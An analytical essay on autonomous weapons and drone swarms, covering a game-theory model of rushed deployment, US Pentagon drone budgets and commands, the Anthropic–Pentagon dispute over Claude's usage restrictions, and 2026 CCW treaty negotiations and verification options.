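Fear of losing control both slows deployment and speeds it up, because a government has reason to test its weapons longer if it worries about them and to hurry if it worries about a rival's. Since 2023, fear of falling behind has shaped American plans more than fear of malfunctions. The planned drones have still arrived late, mostly because of shortages of money and parts.

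### Test or hurry?

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have each built a swarm that needs two more years of tests. Each can finish the tests or deploy early. The table shows the points each state gets from each outcome, with A's first.

| | B tests | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 points by deploying early and 3 by testing. If B deploys early, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. A is therefore one point better off deploying early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy early and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

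These scores leave out malfunctions. Suppose an untested swarm has a 15 percent chance of a disaster, such as an attack on its own side's troops, that would make its owner lose 10 points. The expected loss is 1.5 points, so deploying early is worth 2.5 instead of 4, or 0.5 instead of 2. Testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the chance of disaster is only 5 percent, the expected loss is 0.5 points, and deploying early is still better. The two choices are equally good at a 10 percent chance, where the expected loss is 1 point.

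The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think their own weapons are, and they have to judge this before doing the tests needed to find out. If both governments believe the risk is 5 percent when it is really 15, both deploy early and can expect 0.5 points each instead of 3. Each government may also ignore its rival's losses if its own swarm malfunctions and starts a battle, because it has no selfish reason to count them.

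In this game, each state would deploy early even if it knew that the other was testing, so fear of the rival isn't necessary. Fear matters more when the advantage of going first is small. If a state that deploys alone gets only 2.5 points instead of 4, its best choice is to test if its rival tests and to deploy early if its rival deploys early. Each government then has to guess what the other is doing, and one that wrongly guesses that its rival is deploying early can start the rush.

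### Replicator and its missing thousands

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is an example of the kind of pressure the game describes. Announced in August 2023, it aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within 18 to 24 months. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that the programme was meant to keep pace with China, and that its deadline would probably force early decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to use in weapons.

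The Pentagon missed the target. The Congressional Research Service found that only hundreds of drones had materialised by August 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified and that supporters credit the programme with changing how the Pentagon buys such systems. In Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, the programme's former director said that it had been on track when he left a few months earlier.

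Fear of losing control doesn't seem to have caused the delay. The opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (Defense One, 2026) attributes it to the lack of steady funding and of a permanent office to run the programme. The drone-boat accidents off California led the Pentagon to pause one software contract, but the Navy ordered 30 larger uncrewed vessels the following year. An operator chooses the targets for many of the drones that the Pentagon bought, so a shortage of these drones is weak evidence of its attitude to autonomous weapons.

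### A budget 240 times as large

In late 2025 the Pentagon folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to DefenseScoop (2026), DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

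Much of the money would not buy weapons. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $53.6 billion, which includes $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion for defences against them. Only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the category that sounds closest to swarming.

Congress may provide far less than requested. Most of the request depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft spending bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the bill was still a draft on 19 November.

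In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress approved an earlier one-time fund, the Pentagon had committed only half of it. The senators do not object to autonomous weapons. They want steady annual funding rather than one-time funds, and they too name China first among the threats.

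Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon may give up some expensive traditional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation money doesn't arrive (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Michael also has a role in the senior review under Directive 3000.09, so an official who is trying to buy these weapons quickly is also supposed to stop unsafe ones.

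Factories have also had trouble keeping up. In December 2025 the Army announced a plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 22,320 attack drones after a competition that ended in March, and wanted them all within four and a half months. By 25 August, after more than five months, the manufacturers had delivered 13,440, or 60 percent.

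### A command judged by speed

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, with responsibilities including training and doctrine, according to Arms Control Today. Two days after Hegseth's speech, the Army was setting up its own autonomy command (Demarest 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

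The leaders of Project Agincourt, the effort to plan the new command, wrote in an open letter in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's announcement, describes success as how quickly a battlefield problem leads to a solution that troops can use at scale. An officer judged by speed gains from deploying early, while most of the harm from a malfunction may fall on other people.

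Hegseth has also asked officials to find rules that he can change without new legislation. "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," he told a panel in October, according to Oliverio. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, but it is one of the rules he can change this way.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November with these deadlines:

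- **4 December 2026:** send guidance to the armed forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- **31 December 2026:** confer with Congress about the command's legal powers, including powers to buy equipment.
- **7 January 2027:** nominate a commander.
- **1 October 2027:** reach initial operating capability.

None of these deadlines concerns testing, though testing might not appear in a one-page plan for a headquarters anyway. The command needs approval from Congress. If Congress doesn't act in time, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers the Pentagon already has, according to the memo.

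### What rivals can see of China's swarms

American officials justify much of this haste by pointing to China. China publicises its drone swarms but does not disclose how many it has delivered to its troops. In 2017 the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small drones together. In 2020 one of its institutes released a video of a truck with 48 tubes for launching small attack drones. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, China displayed the Jiutian, a large drone designed to release many smaller ones in flight. State television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones.

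These displays are good evidence that China is investing in swarms. But American planners see the successful launches and have to guess how often the drones failed, whether they would work under jamming, and whether software would choose their targets. Chinese planners have a similar problem, because Hegseth talks publicly about building millions of drones and far fewer have been delivered. If each side judges the other by its announcements, both are likely to overestimate how far behind they are.

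Chinese military writers distrust unreliable AI but also hope AI will help China overtake the United States, so the two pressures in the game exist in China too. There is too little public evidence to tell which is stronger.

### Ukraine could not wait

Delaying deployment to test a weapon does more harm to a country under attack. If the enemy deploys while Ukraine is still testing, Ukraine may lose soldiers and territory every week. Suppose this outcome is worth −1 point instead of 1. Deploying early is worth 2 points minus the expected harm from malfunctions, so it is better as long as that harm is below 3 points. A country at war can therefore rationally accept a weapon that it would have rejected in peacetime.

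Ukraine has hurried to deploy new weapons. In July 2025 its government invited foreign companies to test theirs at the front, which meant using them in combat. It hurried most with terminal guidance. If that software fails, the army usually loses a cheap drone that might have missed anyway. Software that searches for soldiers by itself could attack Ukraine's own troops, especially where the two sides' positions are mixed together. Ukraine's choices suggest that fear of malfunctions affects which decisions armies hand over to software more than how many drones they use.

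This restraint may not last. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting altogether. As jamming improves, keeping a person in charge of each target means losing more drones, and Ukraine has seen Russia launch drones without antennas.

### A supplier that objected

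Suppliers may know more than governments about how their software fails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. Anthropic prohibited the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The most detailed public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

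In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon in January 2026 that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic also kept the restrictions because it thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and it said that giving them up would contradict its values.

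The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use its technology, within the law. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the conditions.

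Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The designation is meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems.

Michael defended the designation in a memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what people ask it. The two conditions were only contract terms, which the company had no technical means to enforce.

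Michael had a stronger argument about delay. He said that Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the conditions. A commander can't wait for a company's answer during a missile attack. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful uses of essential software. But software may not be reliable enough for a use that is lawful in principle, and the Pentagon's reply did not settle whether Claude was.

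Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under two different laws, so the company had to challenge them in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocked one designation | |
| 8 April | | Refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Ruled the first designation unlawful | |
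| 25 September | | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

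Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems but block Hegseth's order that its contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. They may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

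The dispute shows how little one supplier can slow deployment when others are willing to sell. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company that insists on more testing may lose the contract, much as a state that keeps testing may fall behind a rival that deploys. Anthropic also argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If suppliers become afraid to report doubts about their software, leaders will underestimate the risk of malfunctions and see less reason to wait.

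### Is this an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI was not an arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other, but military AI then made up a very small part of defence spending. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, so some military uses of it, such as software to schedule truck repairs, have little to do with an arms race.

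The American figures for 2027 support either view. The $54.6 billion requested for DAWG is a very large increase, but it is only about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence request. The Senate committee's draft provides $6.2 billion, about 0.6 percent of a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion. Both figures also include defences against drones. Nobody outside China has comparable figures for China's spending on swarms, so it is impossible to tell how closely each country's spending follows the other's.

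The motives are also mixed. The Pentagon presented Replicator as a response to China, but DefenseScoop quotes an official who justified part of the 2027 plan by pointing to drone warfare in Ukraine. Applying lessons from another country's war is a different motive from competing with a rival, even if both lead to larger orders.

The term "arms race" can also do harm, because leaders who believe they are in a race may cut testing to win it. But Scharre accepts that rejecting the term doesn't remove the danger. The danger remains as long as each government expects to gain by deploying early, even if spending is low.

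### Better brakes, faster driving

Control features such as an off switch or a time limit should make accidents less harmful, but they may also make commanders more willing to deploy. If such features cut the expected harm of malfunctions from 1.5 points to 0.5, both states in the game switch from testing, which gives them 3 points each, to deploying early, which gives them 1.5 each. Each state's weapons are safer, but both states are worse off because the features don't protect a state from its rival's swarm.

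Civilians could be worse off as well. If control features halve the number of wrongful attacks per 1,000 drones, but commanders then launch three times as many drones, the total number of wrongful attacks rises by half. This is a reason to judge the features by total harm as well as harm per drone, but not a reason to leave them out, since a war may force commanders to launch the drones with or without them.

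The Senate Armed Services Committee evidently sees no conflict between control and wider use, since its draft calls for both. Britain's experience with Brimstone only partly supports the argument. The laser seeker made crews more willing to use the missile, but it did this by making the missile less autonomous.

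## What international limits are proposed, and could they be verified?

A government that fears a rival will rush autonomous weapons into use would benefit from a rule that bound them both, as long as it could tell whether the rival was complying. States have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to work on an instrument for two more years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Compliance would be hard to verify because a software update can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one.

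### What each proposal would forbid

Supporters of a treaty mostly favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban weapons whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice.

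Armed forces should find the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons fairly easy to accept, since their own officers distrust such weapons. But someone has to decide how predictable a weapon must be. A treaty could set a maximum failure rate, though few armies could afford the trials needed to prove that a weapon meets a low limit.

A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply. The ICRC proposes to forbid autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC worries that police forces might also use such weapons, and that armed groups and terrorists could get hold of them. But a drone that attacks lorries also kills their drivers, and governments would argue about whether such a drone targets people "in practice".

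The main proposals for the remaining weapons would limit what they may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Limits on swarm size have had much less attention in Geneva. Kallenborn argued in 2020 for a partial ban that would start with armed swarms and with autonomous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because they could do the most harm. A cap on swarm size would limit how many drones could go wrong together, but an army could split a swarm of 1,000 into ten groups of 100 that run the same software. A flaw in that software could still make all ten groups fail at once.

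Voluntary codes do not ban any weapons. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing governments promise legal reviews, tests, trained operators, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, and a way to switch off systems that do not behave as intended. These commitments are close to what American policy already required.

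A series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) has produced similar promises with shrinking support. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the text from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

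The proposals differ most over weapons that hunt people and over large groups of drones.

| Proposal | A drone that hunts soldiers on foot | 50 drones that hunt tanks for two hours | A ship's gun that shoots down missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Probably banned, since software may miss a surrender | Depends on the tests and the area | Allowed |
| Ban on targeting people | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
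| Limits on other autonomous weapons | Allowed within limits, if no separate ban covers it | Allowed within limits on area, time and strikes | Allowed |
| Cap of 20 drones per swarm | Allowed | Banned, unless the army splits them into three groups | Allowed |
| Political Declaration | Allowed after tests and a legal review | Allowed after tests and a legal review | Allowed after tests and a legal review |

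### The prohibitions in the GGE draft text

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS contained four prohibitions. The group had removed two of them by the time it adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

| Prohibition in the December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL | Probably kept |
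| Using weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires | Removed |
| Attacking civilians or civilian objects with these weapons | Probably kept |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Removed |

The "probably" entries rest on statements after the adoption by the chair and by France, who both said that the report contains prohibitions.

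The chair removed the clause on making and transferring weapons on 3 September. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He said the subject could return in later negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons ending up in the wrong hands. Without the clause, which would have applied long before any attack, the text does not forbid a state to build and sell drones that no army could use lawfully.

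No version of the text since December has banned weapons that target people. In August the ICRC warned that the text should not "merely restate" existing law, but the prohibitions that probably survived mostly do that. For example, deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime with any weapon.

Governments on both sides of the argument agree on some of what is missing. At the preparatory meeting in September, France listed the missing items as reviews of modified weapons, limits on weapons that change their own mission parameters, the technical content of tests, and how to hold people accountable in practice. This supports Hankyoreh 21's account that states dropped the control measure on mission parameters. The United Nations reported that the United States also said the group needed more time to discuss when to review modified weapons.

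### How the November conference ended

The GGE left its most contentious question, what to do next, to the review conference of all 128 parties, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Governments arrived with very different proposals. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that 50 states led by Ireland called on 22 October for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Seven states pressed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The other proposals in the table come from the Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

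| Who proposed it | Time allowed | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | A legally binding treaty |
| 50 states led by Ireland | Three sessions in 2027 | A draft protocol |
| The conference's Swiss president | Two years | A legally binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | A negotiated instrument, legal form left open |
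| United States | Five years | A non-binding agreement |
| **Adopted on 21 November** | **Two years** | **An instrument, legal form left open** |

Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that negotiators then spent hours of the last night on a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

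The result gives the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group will also recommend whether this should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist, a legal news site. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. A diplomat from a country that supports new law said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

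Supporters of a treaty secured a deadline three years earlier than the one the United States proposed, and the conference did not promise the United States that the result would be non-binding. But it postponed the argument over a binding protocol until 2028, when any party can still block one because the voting rule that prevented a decision this time has not changed.

### Who wants what

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the humanitarian harm of war, and it wants the GGE to remain a place for discussion.

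The American position has moved closer to Russia's since the start of 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cites a senior diplomat who said the US position had hardened over six months. The United States formally approached at least six countries to win support for its view of the draft. But it still wants detailed work, and asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and with subgroups for legal and technical questions.

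India and Turkey also prefer something like guidelines. India warned against stigmatising new technology, and Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

China said in September that it supports continued development of rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone, which commits it to little. A treaty based on China's own narrow definition of unacceptable weapons would hardly restrict its armed forces.

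The European powers are divided over tactics. France and Germany joined the 50-state call in October, but Britain did not. By the conference, all three were proposing to leave the legal form open, possibly to find wording that the United States could accept. France had said in September that it could support negotiations but would work towards a mandate that everyone could accept.

Campaigners count support for a binding instrument in several ways. Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries favour one, and at the conference it counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating one. By a stricter measure, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in August that would negotiate from the GGE's draft. These included 66 parties to the CCW, just over half of all its parties.

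The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution only asked the CCW's parties to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A government can vote for that and still resist a treaty, so the result doesn't show that 164 states support a ban.

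### Is existing law enough?

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that international humanitarian law (IHL) already covers every weapon, including ones not yet invented, and that states should work out how to apply it. For example, a commander who sends 50 tank-hunting drones into a crowded town with no idea what they will hit already breaks the law. These governments can also argue that limits set for the drones of 2028 may be too loose or too strict for those of 2038, and that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if software eventually makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

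Most governments at the conference replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automatic target selection in mind. IHL requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" harm, but two commanders could apply these words in good faith and let the same drone search for very different times, such as ten minutes and ten hours. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". IHL also mostly governs what armies do in war, so it does little to stop them from building or selling a dangerous weapon. It does not cover police use in peacetime, which falls under human rights law.

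Governments that all promise to follow "existing law" may also be promising different things, because their legal duties differ. Turkey, Israel and the United States, for example, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Before the report was adopted, Turkey said that "must", wherever it appears in the text, reflects only each state's existing obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

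I find the case for new law more convincing for specific limits than for general principles. A treaty that only required states to follow IHL would add little, and opponents would be right to call it unnecessary. A ban on targeting people, or a limit on how long a drone may search, would settle questions that IHL leaves to each commander. The September deletions removed much of the text that could have settled such questions, so the opponents' argument is stronger against the trimmed text than against the treaty campaigners want.

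### Why inspecting the drone proves little

Arms control inspectors usually look for physical evidence. They can count missile silos, which take years to build, or take samples at a chemical plant. An inspector who opens a drone may find a camera, a small computer and an explosive charge, but these parts can belong to either a drone that waits for an operator's approval or one that attacks any tank it detects. Several drones now in use can do both. The owner could install the permitted software before the inspection and replace it afterward.

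Inspecting the software would help only partly. Inspectors would have to confirm that every drone carries the version they examined, and do so again after each update. They would also have to test any neural network, since they couldn't tell from its code what it would attack. Few governments would let foreigners do this, because anyone who knows how the software recognises a tank can design a better disguise for one. Turkey put on record that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data.

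The number of weapons would also make verification difficult. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 18 inspections a year to check several hundred missiles and bombers. By comparison, the Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years under a single programme. The CCW has never had inspectors for any of its protocols.

### Sealed records of human decisions

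In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around this problem, in a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They wanted to check the decision to attack instead of the weapon. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each time someone uses a remotely operated weapon, the system records what the operator saw, what the operator ordered, and when.
2. A computer calculates a fingerprint of the record, which is a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel of the video would change the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the video from it.
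3. The state keeps the record secret but deposits the fingerprint with an international body.
4. If an attack later looks suspicious, the state hands over the record. Investigators recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the deposited one.

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the deposit. If journalists discovered that a state had bombed a clinic, the state could not then invent an operator's approval. The fingerprints would need little storage. A common type takes up 32 bytes, so one for each of the roughly 820,000 drone hits that Ukraine says it confirmed in 2025 would need about 26 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video.

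But a state could fabricate the approval before depositing the record, for example by having software press the button. It could also leave out attacks it wants to hide. Investigators might find a crater with no matching record, but when both sides fly similar drones, each can blame the other. Even a genuine record shows only that a person approved the attack and how long they took, which might be a fifth of a second. Still, no one outside an army can see that information now.

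Gubrud and Altmann designed the scheme for a ban that requires a person to decide on every attack, but it could also work with a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons. Under such a treaty, the record would contain the mission order, including the area, time limit and types of target, and investigators could compare the order with where and when the drones struck.

### Limits that inspectors could see

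States could instead restrict features that are visible from outside. SALT II, a 1979 treaty on nuclear forces, set a precedent. It required bombers with long-range cruise missiles to look different from similar bombers without them, and the differences had to affect what the aircraft could do. For drones, a treaty might require a working radio or fibre-optic link, or cap the number of launch tubes on a truck.

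A missing antenna is useful evidence that a weapon operates without remote control, as the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia showed. But an antenna doesn't prove human control, because a technician can fit one in minutes and the software can ignore it. Limiting the number of drones per truck would not limit the size of a swarm, since five of China's 48-tube trucks could launch 240 drones. Limits on visible features work better for large, expensive machines, such as $40 million uncrewed ships, because a navy can't easily hide or quickly replace them.

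### Investigating incidents and building confidence

Attacks can be investigated afterwards without peacetime inspections. The December draft called for such investigations but left them to each state, which "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may break the law. In September the chair shortened that paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. An army that investigates itself has a strong incentive to find that a person was in control.

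Additional Protocol I already provides for an international fact-finding commission, but it normally needs the consent of the states involved to investigate. In more than three decades it has carried out one investigation, after an explosion killed a paramedic on a monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine in 2017. An investigation also comes too late for the victims, and the weapon's explosion often destroys the evidence.

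Confidence-building measures would require less of states. The United States suggested in September that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure that would be useful even without an agreement. India also wants states to compare their practices. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a more concrete measure, an agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles. They modelled it on a 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks. The new agreement could require rival drone boats to stay two kilometres apart, and either side could check by radar whether the other complied.

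These measures could prevent some accidental clashes, but they don't limit what a state may build. Governments also tend to share information that makes them look careful. An exchange of official policies would not have revealed when Russia stopped putting modems in its V2U drones.

How much verification a treaty needs depends on what it forbids. A limit on search time would be hard to monitor because outsiders have almost no way to find out whether a drone searched for two hours or three. A ban on targeting people is easier to monitor because, if a drone with no communications link follows and kills a soldier on open ground, it is hard to explain that as anything other than targeting a person. Even then, one such case would show only that one drone violated the ban, and the government could call it a malfunction.

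### Why the ban on blinding lasers has held

A ban can work without inspectors, as the one on blinding lasers has. In October 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had offered such a weapon for sale that year, and the Pentagon was developing its own, which it cancelled that October. China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France all joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

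Armed forces gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people, and they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They also feared for their own troops' eyes. The protocol's ban was narrow, and states agreed to it before many armies depended on blinding lasers. Large-scale use would also have been hard to hide, because hospitals would have had to treat many blinded soldiers.

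Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. Armies facing heavy jamming have a strong reason to want such weapons, some are already in use, and investigators can't tell from a victim's injuries whether a person or software chose the target. The proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects comes closest to meeting the conditions, because commanders have little use for such weapons. Armies would give up more under a ban on targeting people, since drones now cause many of the casualties among soldiers in Ukraine.

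### What the landmine withdrawals show

The 1997 landmine treaty was a much more ambitious ban because many armies still relied on anti-personnel mines. Canada and other supporters negotiated it outside the CCW after consensus talks there had produced only weak restrictions. More than 160 states joined, though not the United States, Russia or China. Its members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared.

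Then Russia invaded Ukraine and laid mines on an enormous scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. Ukraine could not leave, because a state at war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

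These countries stayed in the treaty as long as they thought a Russian invasion unlikely. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same problem sooner, since Russia already appears to use them. Still, more than 150 states remained in the treaty. Most of them don't border a hostile power that uses the banned weapon, which probably matters most to whether a state stays.

### Would a treaty without the major powers help?

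Supporters could leave the CCW and write their own treaty, as states did for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster munitions. They could also go to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3 in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider such a route for autonomous weapons. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because only the CCW brings the main military powers together with everyone else.

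A treaty can affect states that never join. In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions each pick out a vehicle and attack it. The United States has not joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the company said the political climate made it hard to get approval for foreign sales, and some investors avoided firms that made cluster bombs. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put similar pressure on manufacturers, particularly in Europe, and shape what allies agree to do together.

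Suppliers of small drones would be harder to influence than Textron, which was the only manufacturer of its bomb and needed its government's permission to sell it abroad. Small drones use ordinary commercial cameras, motors and computers, and anyone can download recognition software. The Russian V2U carries an Nvidia computer despite American export controls.

A treaty without the major powers would therefore mainly help keep autonomous weapons that target people from spreading to the police forces and smaller armies of its members. It would do little for Ukraine or anyone else facing Russian drones. It might also give the United States and Russia an excuse to stop negotiating, though after 2028 supporters may decide that they would lose little by going ahead without them.
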